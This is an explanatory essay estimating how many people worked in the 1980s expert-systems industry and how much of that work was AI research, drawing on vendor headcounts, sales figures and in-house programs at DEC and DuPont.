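# How many people worked in the 1980s expert-systems industry, and how much of their work was AI research

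## The expert-systems boom and the problem of counting its workers

An expert system is a program that applies facts and rules from human specialists to a narrow task, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking that a computer order includes all the parts it needs. Expert systems were the best-known commercial product of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1980s. From about 1980, companies hired people to write them, to sell software tools for writing them and to build special computers to run them. By the early 1990s, many of those companies had failed, merged or moved into other lines of business. The boom employed thousands of people, but nobody counted them at the time. It is even harder to tell how many did AI research and how many sold, installed or adapted what university laboratories had already worked out.

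### What the industry made and sold

Much of the industry modeled its systems on MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise physicians on treating infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the subject. The inference engine is a general program that chains rules together to reach a conclusion about a particular case. MYCIN mostly ran backwards. It started from a question, found the rules whose conclusions would answer it, and then prompted the physician for the facts those rules required.

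A rule can be very simple. A demonstration in *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a later chapter of the same book, has only one: if the problem is with payroll, and the company has more than 1,000 employees, then one of the tools to use is a large computer. The program recommended a large computer when the user entered a payroll problem at IBM, but it reached no conclusion about an inventory problem at Stanford because nobody had yet written a rule about inventory. Working systems had more rules, but they too could not handle problems that their rules didn't cover. *AI memories*, a recollection on Software Memories by someone who dealt with AI companies in the 1980s, says that any product could handle tens of rules and a good one hundreds, and that only a few expert systems had thousands.

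MYCIN's inference engine was meant to contain no medical knowledge, so in principle it could work on other subjects. Bill van Melle began testing this at Stanford in 1974. Using a Pontiac service manual, he wrote fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn and found that MYCIN's procedures could work with them. The group then developed EMYCIN, short for "essential MYCIN", for people who wanted to build their own systems. The trade called such a product a shell, meaning an expert system without its knowledge, which the customer supplied. Shells became the main product of the best-known software firms, and they were expensive. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), an MIT thesis that draws on more than twenty interviews with people involved in the industry, lists IntelliCorp's shell KEE at $60,000 and M.1, a simpler product from its rival Teknowledge, at $12,000.

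A knowledge engineer filled the shell by interviewing specialists, turning their answers into rules, running the rules on sample cases and going back to the specialists about the mistakes. The software firm Inference took six months to build the first prototype, with 520 rules, of a system to help American Express decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. Few customers had staff who could do such work. According to Phillips, the vendors (the firms that sold AI hardware, software or services) had expected to sell shells like any other software but ended up supplying a lot of consulting too. The sale of one shell could therefore create work at the vendor, at the customer or at both, but the customer's staff who did this work would not appear on any AI company's payroll.

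The special computers were Lisp machines, workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI at the time. Lisp lets a program treat other programs as data, and MYCIN's developers chose it because they could change a rule and test it immediately. Large Lisp programs overtaxed the shared computers of the 1970s. Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight of MIT's AI laboratory had built a prototype of a machine designed around the language by 1974. Building and selling these machines took circuit designers, factory workers and a sales force, most of whom didn't need to know much about AI.

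### From the first firms to the mergers

Inference opened near Los Angeles in 1979. In 1980 people from the MIT laboratory founded two competing makers of Lisp machines, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). In a student history of Symbolics, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues count 21 founders, most of them from the laboratory. Stanford researchers also started IntelliGenetics, later renamed IntelliCorp, in 1980. A group of twenty researchers founded Teknowledge in 1981, and Carnegie Group, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed in 1983.

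Governments added to the excitement. In 1981 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. About 60 percent of the program's funds went to industry, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a National Research Council history of computing. Investors were keen too. IntelliGenetics sold shares to the public in December 1983 and Symbolics in November 1984. Teknowledge followed in March 1986, at a price 81 times its annualized operating earnings.

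The hardware business fell first. Ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, could by then run Lisp software for much less money, and according to Phillips, everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one by 1987. LMI filed for bankruptcy on April 1 of that year. DARPA began cutting its AI spending in the late 1980s, which hurt the firms that had grown through government contracts. In *The Lisp Machine*, written from inside Symbolics in July 1991, Withington (1991) defended the design but conceded "the demise of many Lisp Machine vendors".

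The software firms declined more slowly. Teknowledge merged with American Cimflex, a supplier of manufacturing systems, around the end of 1988. Palladian, which sold financial advice software to corporations, closed in May 1989. Intelligent Technology Group, which supplied portfolio software to banks, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1991, and a deal to sell IntelliCorp collapsed that November. Artificial Intelligence Corporation (AICorp) raised $21.4 million from a share offering in June 1990, three years after LMI failed, but merged with its direct competitor Aion in 1992.

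These firms reached their peak headcounts on different dates, so adding those peaks together will count some people twice, once at a firm that later shrank and again at the firm that hired them next.

### Four counts of the same workforce

The size of the workforce matters mainly because it affects some forecasts of general AI, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. These forecasts measure the field's past effort in researcher-years, so the forecaster has to decide whether to count the staff of firms like Symbolics and Teknowledge. The founders' careers suggest that the staff belong in the total, though the wine-selection program that Teknowledge's salesmen took to corporate customers is a reason for caution.

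Much of the disagreement comes from counting different people. An invented firm of 100 people illustrates the differences. It sells a shell, builds expert systems for clients, and stays the same size for five years. The last column gives person-years, each equal to one person working full time for one year.

| Count | Who is in it | People | Person-years over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Everyone on the payroll | 100 | 500 |
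| Technical staff | Employees who design, program or encode knowledge | 55 | 275 |
| People building AI systems | Technical staff who work mainly on expert systems, shells or other AI programs | 30 | 150 |
| People doing AI research | Builders who work mainly on finding new methods | 5 | 25 |

Forty-five of the 100 work in sales, training, accounts and management. Another 25 are programmers and testers who connect the shell to customers' databases or adapt it to new computers, which is skilled work but much the same as at any software company. The other 30 are builders. Eighteen are knowledge engineers on client projects, seven maintain the inference engine, and five try out ways of reasoning that no product yet uses. Only those last five do AI research, so calling all 100 "AI researchers" overstates the number by a factor of 20.

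Even the figure of 25 person-years may be too high for a forecaster's purposes. The five researchers might spend part of their week on customers' problems, or study methods that are useful only for scheduling factories. Research-equivalent years allow for this by multiplying each person-year by the share of it that counts as research toward general AI. If that share is one half, the 25 person-years come to 12.5 research-equivalent years, compared with 500 person-years on the firm's payroll over the same five years.

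The proportions would vary with the type of business. A maker of Lisp machines could have a large technical staff but few people building AI systems, since designing a processor or an operating system is not AI work, even when the buyers are AI laboratories. At an airline or a bank, the count has to begin with the in-house AI staff who build systems for the employer's own use, because the full payroll also includes employees such as pilots and tellers.

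"People building AI systems" is the hardest category to define. One of the most celebrated expert systems of the period was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers. In a comment on the Software Memories post, a programmer who helped move XCON from research into company use recalls that complicated, special-purpose Lisp code, rather than the rules, solved the hardest parts of the problem. This is one person's recollection, decades later, but it shows why technique is a poor test of whom to include. Someone who wrote that code was building an expert system as much as the person who wrote the rules, and belongs in the same count.

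### The same difficulty in 2026

AI workers are still hard to count, even with better data. In June 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a new estimate of the American AI workforce. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) argue that earlier estimates combined people who build AI systems, people who adopt AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI may change. They tried to count only the builders. Specialists read 1,023 job advertisements and marked those for AI development. The team used these to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and ran it on about 485 million US advertisements from 2010 to early 2026. They then assumed that the share of AI jobs among an occupation's advertisements matched the share among its current workers.

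The result was about 519,000 AI developers in the United States in March 2026. CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million for the same labor market, about 54 times as many. Job titles were also a poor guide, since only 52 percent of the advertisements for data scientists were for AI development.

The new figure has weaknesses. The authors acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether employment in AI jobs can be estimated from advertisements. They also checked the classifier on only 108 advertisements, roughly half of them for AI development, whereas such jobs make up about three in every thousand of the full set. That test cannot show how many false positives the classifier produces when AI development jobs are so rare. Still, such errors would have to be enormous to match the difference made by changing the definition.

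CSET's builders are roughly the people who build AI systems in the invented firm, plus some project managers. Rathinam and Kinoshita do not separate research from the rest of development, so a forecaster who wanted researcher-years for 2026 would have to make that split.

The distinction between building and adopting also applies fairly well to the 1980s. Applied Expert Systems, a Boston-area firm, sold a program called PlanPower to financial planners, some of whom feared it would take their jobs. The firm's programmers were builders. The planners who used the program were adopters, and those who feared for their jobs were exposed to it. Neither group of planners belongs in any of the four counts.

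### Why no official series exists

Official statistics sort workers by occupation and firms by industry, and in the 1980s neither classification had a category for AI. A census office would most likely have counted a knowledge engineer as a programmer or systems analyst, and Symbolics as a computer manufacturer. Luke Koslosky, writing for CSET in April 2026, observes that official labor statistics still do not neatly capture AI work. Occupational categories lag behind technology, so a count based on them includes whole occupations in which only some people develop AI and misses AI developers in occupations otherwise unrelated to AI.

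AI work was also scattered across firms in other industries. More than 20 of the 30 prime contractors for software or AI research in the Strategic Computing Program were established defense companies, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*. DEC had a sizable internal group. Some employers had good reason to keep quiet about their work. At a small conference in 1984, a man from United Airlines said the airline had built its own system for pricing flights and was gaining more than $100 million a year from it. One attendee, who later described the talk in a Software Memories post, assumed the speaker had misspoken, though others in the room took the figure seriously. United did not let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time.

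Asking people whether they worked in AI would have solved only part of this problem. Many engineers who built machines to recognize speech or patterns did not think of themselves as AI researchers. Use of the label also rose and fell with fashion. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any longer, and she concludes that AI was "not, in fact, an industry".

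The closest thing to an official series tracks federal spending on AI research in the United States, not workers. Including Strategic Computing, that spending rose from about $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Applied work made up 69 percent of the 1988 total with Strategic Computing and 46 percent without it, though the National Research Council's history calls such budget categories somewhat arbitrary. The figures exclude private funding. There is no agreed series for the industry's revenue either, and Phillips found that very reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

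AI is still hard to measure as an industry, so the American Enterprise Institute held a workshop on the problem. Its organizers favor following people from job to job over surveying firms about their use of AI. For the 1980s, that would mean tracing thousands of careers through companies that have mostly disappeared.

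## Payroll figures from the companies that sold AI

The vendors are the easiest part of the workforce to count, because investors, customers and reporters all wanted to know how big they were. But the two best sources, a 1985 market report and the MIT thesis by Phillips, give headcounts for only ten of the main firms, and most of those figures date from 1984 and early 1985, before the boom peaked. Including estimates for the missing firms and years, the main vendors employed roughly 900 to 1,300 people in mid-1984, 1,600 to 2,700 in mid-1986, and 1,400 to 2,700 in mid-1988. These figures cover all employees, not just technical staff.

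### Staff counts from 1984 and early 1985

The market report is *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), by the market research company INPUT, which interviewed specialized AI vendors and profiled five of them in detail. Three of the profiles list staff by department, so the totals can be checked. The report has no month of publication, but the latest events in the profiles are from December 1984, and INPUT writes of early 1985 as still to come, so the headcounts it calls current date from about January 1985.

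IntelliCorp grew from 17 employees in June 1983 to 83 in June 1984. Its first public share offering, in the same year as this growth, raised $8.5 million after costs. Growth then slowed, and the company had about 94 employees around January 1985. Some of the 94 had little to do with expert systems for industry, because one of the company's two divisions sold software to genetic engineers and ran a national computing service for molecular biologists under a contract with the National Institutes of Health. INPUT does not say how many people worked in each division.

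INPUT lists 90 employees at the head of its Teknowledge profile and 105, as of October 1984, in the text. In its profiles of IntelliCorp and AICorp, the number at the head matches the one the text gives for the end of the fiscal year. Teknowledge's fiscal year ended in June, so the company most likely grew from 90 people in June 1984 to 105 in October. Its federal subsidiary in southern California employed only four people, so it can't account for the difference of 15.

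AICorp shrank from 60 employees in March 1984 to 54 around January 1985, even though investors had put in another $5 million in June and the industry as a whole was hiring. AICorp sold a program that let office staff question a database in ordinary English, and INPUT considered the company by far the leader in that market.

Two smaller firms in New Haven, Connecticut, worked on similar software. Cognitive Systems had 23 employees. Intelligent Business Systems sold accounting systems with an English-language interface from Cognitive Systems. Its profile lists 26 employees at the top and 27 in the text. The department headcounts add up to 26, so the 27 looks like a mistake.

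INPUT also reports that Applied Expert Systems, which made the financial planning program PlanPower, had 50 employees. It describes the firm as very secretive, and there is no breakdown by department to check the number against.

### Scattered figures for later years

Phillips is the main source for the years after 1985. She took her headcounts mostly from the business press and Harvey Newquist's 1994 history of the industry, *The Brain Makers*, so they are only as accurate as what companies told reporters.

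Symbolics, the largest firm, had reached 300 employees by the beginning of 1984. It grew to its peak and then shrank in several rounds. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes how Brian Sear, who arrived as chief operating officer in December 1986, cut staff and made himself unpopular. Russell Noftsker, a founder and the chairman, laid off more people in 1987. The next employee figure is 450, after further cuts under Jay Wurts, who became chief executive in 1988. Phillips cites a *Forbes* article from October 1989 for Wurts's cuts, so the figure could date from any month between his arrival and that autumn.

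The rival Lisp-machine maker LMI employed 170 people in 1985. It had not made a profit since 1980, but it raised another $18.1 million from investors in 1985. In the summer of 1986, the group behind its software for controlling industrial processes left to start Gensym. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987.

Gold Hill, which sold a version of Lisp for personal computers, had 85 employees at its height. It was down to 21 by March 1990, when it laid off 11 of them. AICorp bought a smaller firm, 1st Class Expert Systems, in the spring of 1990, and together they employed 140 people. Carnegie Group had grown to 175 by 1992, but it lost its defense business that year and laid off a fifth of its staff, or about 35 people if it still had 175.

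| Vendor | Date | Headcount | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Start of 1984 | 300 | Phillips | Fair: a round number from a later account |
| Symbolics | 1988 or 1989 | 450 | Phillips | Fair: exact date uncertain |
| LMI | 1985 | 170 | Phillips | Fair: the only figure for the firm |
| IntelliCorp | June 1983 | 17 | INPUT | Good |
| IntelliCorp | June 1984 | 83 | INPUT | Good |
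| IntelliCorp | About January 1985 | 94 | INPUT | Good, though approximate |
| Teknowledge | Probably June 1984 | 90 | INPUT | Fair: date inferred |
| Teknowledge | October 1984 | 105 | INPUT | Good |
| AICorp | March 1984 | 60 | INPUT | Good |
| AICorp | About January 1985 | 54 | INPUT | Good: departments add up |
| AICorp with 1st Class | Spring 1990 | 140 | Phillips | Good for the pair, with no split |
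| Cognitive Systems | About January 1985 | 23 | INPUT | Good: departments add up |
| Intelligent Business Systems | About January 1985 | 26 | INPUT | Good, despite the stray 27 |
| Applied Expert Systems | About January 1985 | 50 | INPUT | Fair: a round number |
| Gold Hill | Between 1984 and 1990 | 85 | Phillips | Weak: a peak without a date |
| Gold Hill | Early March 1990 | 21 | Phillips | Good: trade press at the time |
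| Carnegie Group | 1992 | 175 | Phillips | Good for 1992, indirect for the 1980s |

Reporters tended to mention a company's headcount when it was celebrating or laying people off, so the later figures come from peaks and the aftermath of layoffs more often than from ordinary years. Interpolating between two peaks will overestimate headcount in the years between them.

### Filling in the missing years

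There are two simple ways to estimate a headcount between two known dates. One assumes that the firm added the same number of people each month, and the other that it grew by the same percentage each month. Suppose a firm had N₀ people at the first date and N₁ at the second, and let s be the fraction of the time between them that had passed. The two estimates are:

- equal numbers: N₀ + s × (N₁ − N₀)
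- equal percentages: N₀ × (N₁ / N₀)ˢ

IntelliCorp grew from 17 people to 83, and for December 1983, halfway between those two counts, the first method gives 50 people and the percentage method gives 38. For a growing firm, the percentage method always gives the lower figure between the two dates, so the two results can serve as high and low estimates. Two people were running LMI in 1980, and it had 170 employees in 1985, so the methods give about 135 and 70 for the middle of 1984. For AICorp they give 70 to 80 people in the middle of 1986 and 100 to 110 in the middle of 1988. The AICorp estimates are probably a little high, because some of the company's growth up to 1990 came from buying 1st Class.

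The percentage method gives estimates that are too low when a firm grows quickly at first and then levels off. Carnegie Group started in 1983 with four scientists and a chief executive. Steady percentage growth from those five people to 175 in 1992 would leave it with only about 17 in the middle of 1986, which is implausibly few for a company that had raised $11 million by then. A straight line to 1992 gives better low estimates of about 65 people in 1986 and 100 in 1988. If Carnegie Group instead reached 175 by the middle of 1988 and stayed there, it would have had about 105 people in 1986 and 175 in 1988, and these are used as the high estimates.

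#### The peak at Symbolics

Symbolics matters more than any other firm, but its busiest years fall between the dates of the two headcounts, 300 and 450, so its size in those years has to be roughly estimated from sales. Graylin and colleagues report product and service revenue totaling $114.2 million in fiscal 1986 and $81.1 million in fiscal 1988. If Symbolics had 450 employees in 1988 and sales per employee were the same in both years, it had about 630 employees in 1986.

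That is probably too low, since Symbolics must have employed more than 450 people for at least part of fiscal 1988, before the cuts were complete. If it averaged 675 employees that year and then lost a third of them, the same calculation gives 950 for 1986. A peak of 630 to 950 is therefore reasonable, where the lower figure applies if the cuts came early and the higher if they came late. A payroll record or company filing from 1986 would be much better evidence than either number.

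#### Firms with no headcount for the peak years

For several software firms, the only clue to headcount is what founders remember about sales. Many of these founders spoke at a meeting of expert-systems pioneers in May 2018, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Peter Friedland, a founder of IntelliCorp, gave its 1985 revenue as about $9 million. The company had 94 employees at the start of that year, so its revenue was about $96,000 per person. Gensym had annual revenue of $35 million and just over 250 employees when Phillips wrote in 1999, or about $140,000 per person. Dividing a software firm's sales by these two amounts gives a high and a low estimate of its headcount.

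Estimating headcount from sales is crude, and it would fail badly for a firm that had only just started selling. IntelliCorp had taken in only $25,000 for each person on its payroll at the end of fiscal 1984, and investors were paying most of the wages. By the late 1980s the surviving firms depended more on revenue from customers, so their sales are a better guide to how many people they employed.

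Friedland said IntelliCorp's sales peaked at about $20 million a couple of years after 1985, which suggests 140 to 210 employees in 1988 and somewhat fewer in 1986. Advanced Decision Systems, a California firm that five people founded in 1979, built decision-making software, mostly for the military. Brian McCune, one of its early managers, said in another session for the Computer History Museum that its sales also passed $20 million in the late 1980s, so it would have been about the same size. Syntelligence, which sold expert systems to banks and insurers, took in $10 million to $20 million a year, its co-founder Peter Hart told the museum, which suggests 70 to 210 employees.

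Inference's headcount is harder to estimate. Brad Allen, who helped build its shell in the spring of 1984, remembered sales of about $1 million a month within a few months of the launch that summer. A full year at that rate would bring in $12 million, which implies 85 to 125 employees. But INPUT expected customers to spend only $20 million on all expert-system shells in 1985, and it is hard to believe that Inference took more than half of that when competitors were selling KEE and S.1. Allen may have remembered a few very good months. Halving his sales figure gives a low estimate of about 45 people.

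Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million, so it spent about $24 million. At $100,000 to $150,000 per employee, including rent, equipment and travel, that would support 160 to 240 people. The true number may be lower, because companies in trouble often write off old investments, which adds to the loss but doesn't pay salaries. Teknowledge was also laying people off that year.

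Applied Expert Systems had annual revenue of $8 million to $9 million, which immediately fell to $2 million when its main customer, the insurance company Travelers, stopped using the firm. It may have had as many as 90 employees in 1988 or as few as 20, depending on whether Travelers had left by then. Palladian spent more than $20 million of venture capital between 1984 and August 1987, enough to employ perhaps 50 to 80 people at its peak.

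Lucid, which made Lisp software for ordinary workstations, never had revenue above $5 million and probably had no more than about 50 employees. There is even less evidence about the size of Neuron Data and Aion. Each had three founders, and Neuron Data began with $250,000 of venture capital. The estimates for both are guesses, but neither firm was large enough in 1986 to change the total by much.

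#### Texas Instruments and Xerox

Texas Instruments (TI) and Xerox also sold Lisp machines, but most of their employees made or sold other things, so their full payrolls would not show how many people worked on AI. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* gives TI's result for industrial automation and artificial intelligence together, so even a breakdown of staff along those lines would mix people who worked on Lisp machines with people who made factory controls.

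Market shares give a rough size for the TI and Xerox units. In 1986 TI had 12 percent of the market and Xerox 9 percent, compared with LMI's 13 percent. If both needed as many people per sale as LMI had in 1985, TI's unit had about 155 people and Xerox's about 120. Both companies already had factories, repair staff and sales offices, so they could probably manage with fewer, and the low estimate is half as many. The two units together therefore had an estimated 140 to 275 people in 1986.

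The estimate for 1984 is half of that, because TI only introduced its machine that year. By 1988 demand had weakened, but TI was still selling the machine, and Xerox had moved its AI business into a new company, Envos, which it shut down a year later. The 1988 range therefore runs from half the 1986 low estimate to the 1986 high estimate.

### Totals for 1984, 1986 and 1988

The estimates refer to the middle of each year. Where a firm has a count close to that date, the range is narrow.

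| Vendor | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 350–430 | 630–950 | 450–675 |
| LMI | 70–135 | 75–170 | 0 |
| TI and Xerox Lisp-machine units | 70–140 | 140–275 | 70–275 |
| IntelliCorp | 83 | 120–165 | 140–210 |
| Teknowledge | 90–105 | 130–165 | 160–240 |
| Inference | 10–30 | 45–125 | 45–125 |
| Carnegie Group | 25–40 | 65–105 | 100–175 |
| AICorp | 55–60 | 70–80 | 100–110 |
| Applied Expert Systems | 25–35 | 50–90 | 20–90 |
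| Gold Hill | 5–15 | 45–85 | 50–85 |
| Cognitive Systems and Intelligent Business Systems | 35–50 | 25–50 | 25–50 |
| Advanced Decision Systems | 80–115 | 110–160 | 145–210 |
| Syntelligence | 20–60 | 45–135 | 70–210 |
| Palladian, Lucid, Neuron Data and Aion | 10–30 | 80–170 | 70–200 |
| **Total, rounded** | **930–1,330** | **1,630–2,730** | **1,450–2,660** |

The 1984 total is the most reliable, because about three-quarters of its low figure comes from firms with a headcount taken within about a year of that date. For 1986 only LMI has such a headcount, and for 1988 only Symbolics might. Most of the table's figures for those years are calculated from a few sales figures and people's memories.

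It's unlikely that every low estimate or every high one is right, so the true totals probably lie some way inside the ranges. They could still be far from the middle, because many of the software estimates use the same two figures for sales per person. If typical sales per person were $80,000, IntelliCorp, Syntelligence and Advanced Decision Systems would all have had more employees than the table's high estimates.

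Hardware companies employed about half of the vendors' staff in 1986, between 845 and 1,395 people. By 1988 they employed 520 to 950. Over the same period, the software firms went from about 790 to 1,330 people to between 930 and 1,710. The collapse of the Lisp machine may therefore have cut the total by much less than one would expect from the fall of Symbolics and LMI. That depends on the least reliable numbers in the table, particularly those for Syntelligence and Advanced Decision Systems. If both companies were at the bottom of their ranges in 1988, software staff grew more slowly and the total fell more clearly.

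Assuming headcounts changed at a steady rate between the three dates, the vendors in the table account for about 5,600 to 9,400 person-years from mid-1984 to mid-1988. The estimate leaves out the early years, when most firms had only a few dozen employees, and the years after 1988, when several still had more than a hundred.

### Small firms that left few records

The table overrepresents companies that sold shares to the public, raised a lot of venture capital or had founders whom historians wanted to interview. Phillips estimates that there were ultimately dozens of expert-systems companies but profiles only some of them. INPUT names several others without giving their headcounts, including Smart Systems Technology in Virginia, which had built a system for diagnosing faults in aircraft test equipment, and Brattle Research in Massachusetts, which wrote software for searching financial news.

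AICorp was a fairly prominent firm, but industry veterans remembered little about it at the 2018 meeting. When the moderator, Burton Grad, asked about the company, Symantec's founder, Gary Hendrix, knew who had started it and what it sold, but he had paid it little attention because it served a different market. Nobody else could add much. The Computer History Museum's transcript therefore contains almost nothing on AICorp's size, but INPUT had counted the company's staff by department in the 1980s. Smaller firms rarely had their staff counted this way.

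The total is too low because the table is missing some firms. Thirty more vendors with 15 employees each would add 450 people, about a fifth of the middle estimate for 1986. The omissions also make the typical vendor look bigger than it was, so multiplying the average size of the firms in the table by "dozens" of companies would give far too many people.

These figures exclude the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Texas. Its former researcher Doug Lenat told the Computer History Museum that it had 450 people at one point. Member companies paid for its research and it worked on much besides AI, so adding its staff to those of vendors would mix two kinds of organization. The figures also exclude Battelle Memorial Institute, which INPUT lists as a seller of expert systems. Battelle was a large research organization with a great deal of other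 business, so its full headcount, like TI's, would include many people who didn't work on expert systems.

### People who worked for more than one firm

AI specialists changed employers often. In 1983 Symbolics laid off a group of programmers who were trying to make Lisp run on ordinary computers, and they helped start Lucid. Tony Slocum, who became Lucid's chief executive, came from IntelliCorp. Several TI managers moved to IntelliCorp, including Tom Kehler, who later ran it. Advanced Decision Systems turned its document-search project into a separate company, Verity, in 1988. McCune recalled that afterward new recruits all wanted to create the next Verity.

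These moves don't affect the total for a single date if every firm's headcount is from that date. A programmer who went from Symbolics to Lucid in 1983 is on only one payroll in mid-1984, but could be counted twice in a total of everyone who worked in the industry during the decade.

An invented example shows how large the overcount can be. Two vendors each keep a staff of 100 for five years. At the end of each of the first four years, 20 people leave each vendor and 20 others replace them, half of them from the other vendor. Nobody returns to a vendor they have left. Over the five years, each payroll includes 180 different people, so adding the two payrolls gives 360. But 80 people appear on both, so only 280 people worked at the two vendors.

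Two hundred jobs lasting five years each come to 1,000 person-years, however many people held them. Person-years are therefore safer than a count of people for comparing the 1980s with other periods. A list of former employees is still useful for tracing where ideas and skills went, but its length depends on turnover as well as on how much work was done.

A count of person-years can also be wrong when someone works for two organizations at the same time. Edward Feigenbaum helped found IntelliCorp and Teknowledge while he was a professor at Stanford. Roger Schank chaired Yale's computer science department, ran its AI laboratory and helped start both of the New Haven firms. Treating either man as a full-time employee everywhere he had a role would count one year of his work as three or four.

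According to Graylin and colleagues, most of the first people Symbolics paid, not only its founders, stayed in the MIT laboratory because the company had no equipment for them to use. In exchange, MIT could use the company's software in the laboratory for free. Anyone adding MIT's researchers to the vendors' staff for those early years would need to check for names on both lists to avoid counting people twice.

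## Reports on AI groups inside corporations and government agencies

In-house groups, which built expert systems for their own employers, are harder to count than vendors' staff because a chemical company or an insurer had no reason to tell investors how many knowledge engineers it employed. In the late 1980s, in-house groups in the United States probably had the equivalent of 1,000 to 3,900 full-time people, compared with 1,400 to 2,700 employees at the main vendors in mid-1988. The range is wide because few employers published a number, and those that did were usually proud of what they had built.

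Two of the best-documented companies organized the work in opposite ways. DEC trained specialists and put them in a central organization. DuPont, the chemical company, taught large numbers of ordinary employees to write small systems alongside their usual jobs. A headcount is therefore a fair guide to the effort at DEC but very misleading for DuPont.

### DEC and the upkeep of XCON

John McDermott and his colleagues first developed XCON at Carnegie Mellon University, under the name R1. The program took a customer's order for one of DEC's VAX computers, added any missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. Technical editors had been doing this by hand and had become a bottleneck.

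Carnegie Mellon delivered XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes how DEC then formed a maintenance group, mostly from engineers who were not AI experts. Nobody in the group knew OPS-4, the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over the program, which by then had about 1,000 rules.

XCON kept growing. Polit, who worked in one of DEC's AI groups, gives a figure of 2,500 rules, probably as of 1983, when he gave the talk his article is based on. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history by KubeDojo, gives about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions in November 1983. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules and estimates that about half of them changed every year. DEC was writing a successor in a new language, RIME,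 because XCON was becoming harder to change.

Revising half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100 rules, or about 14 every working day. If one person could revise and test a rule in a day, XCON needed about 14 people for upkeep alone. At three days per rule, it needed about 42. These staffing figures are only an illustration of how one successful system could occupy a whole department for years after its launch.

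People outside the AI staff also did some of the upkeep. According to KubeDojo, technical editors who had once configured orders themselves later checked XCON's output and reported mistakes. A count of AI staff would leave them out. DEC could easily afford this labor. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article that seems to date from 1987, puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year, enough to employ 170 to 250 people at $100,000 to $150,000 each.

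DEC's other early AI groups were small. An offshoot of the XCON group had four AI professionals, who built expert systems for other departments on contract. Polit's group had six, all with graduate degrees. Several departments were competing for the few trained AI researchers available, so none could hire many.

DEC responded by training its own people. Students took a fourteen-week introduction to AI and then spent nine months as apprentices, either at a university or in one of DEC's AI groups, for a total of about a year of full-time training. Polit is clear that the program was meant to supply people who could support DEC's systems, not to produce AI researchers.

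By February 1988 the effort was much larger. DEC's *mgmt memo* (1988), a newsletter for the company's managers, announced that over 400 people were moving to an AI Technology Center in Marlboro, Massachusetts. Not all of them were new AI staff, since the center brought together groups from across the company and Polit had already described an organization with the same name. The center was also a small part of DEC, which had been hiring about 100 people a day for two years.

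The center had five main groups, and only two of them built systems mainly for DEC's own use. One was responsible for XCON and other manufacturing systems, and the other served the engineers who repaired customers' computers. The remaining three developed products for sale, advised customers and handled marketing. A small research group from a different part of the company also moved into the center. DEC did not say how many of the 400 people worked in each group. If the five main groups had been equal in size and made up the total, about 160 people would have worked on in-house systems.

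DEC was therefore a vendor as well as a user. This section includes its AI staff because the vendor totals left them out, and DEC did not give the numbers needed to divide them between the two roles. By the end of the decade, XCON was only part of the in-house work. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) reviews ten years of building a set of configuration systems.

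### DuPont's part-time builders

Ed Mahler, a chemical engineer, started an informal AI group at DuPont in 1985, and the company created a post for him the next year. He told Time that DuPont had 200 systems in use by about 1987 and that he expected 2,000 by 1990. He attributed this growth to falling costs, since even sophisticated systems could by then run on personal computers.

In *Managing Expert System Development Integration and Deployment in Large Company Environments*, Mockler (1991) introduced Mahler to a conference as the leader of an effort that "currently spans over 2000 employees". That figure may include people who took a course, wrote a system or only used one, along with the few who ran the program full time, so it should not be read as the size of an AI department. Mockler doesn't count these people separately or give the size of Mahler's central group. The figure is also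 distinct from Mahler's forecast of 2,000 systems.

Suppose that 1,500 of the employees had learned to write small systems and that each gave 5 percent of their time to it, or about two hours a week. Together they would do

1,500 × 0.05 = 75 person-years of work a year.

Both inputs are illustrative, and the result is proportional to each. If the 1,500 people spent 1 percent of their time on this work, they would do 15 person-years of it, and at 20 percent they would do 300. But counting them all as full-time staff would make DuPont's AI workforce almost as large as the low estimate for all the main vendors in 1986.

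The number of systems gives a rough check on the figure of 75. If a small system took one person a month to build, and DuPont built its first 200 over two years, the work took about 8 person-years a year. Going from 200 systems to 2,000 in three years would have taken 50 person-years a year, plus time for repairs and updates. So 75 is plausible for the end of the decade if Mahler's forecast came true, but too high for the early years. A range of 10 to 75 covers both periods.

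DuPont's approach also combined the usually separate roles of the specialist who knows the subject and the knowledge engineer who writes the rules. *Small tailored expert systems for private companies*, a conference paper on the construction industry, recommends this combination for small but critical problems. It attributes the industry's lack of interest in expert systems partly to the need for highly trained developers, and suggests giving shells to employees who already know the work. A survey of job titles would not have identified an engineer who spent a few afternoons writing rules about a pump as someone building an expert system.

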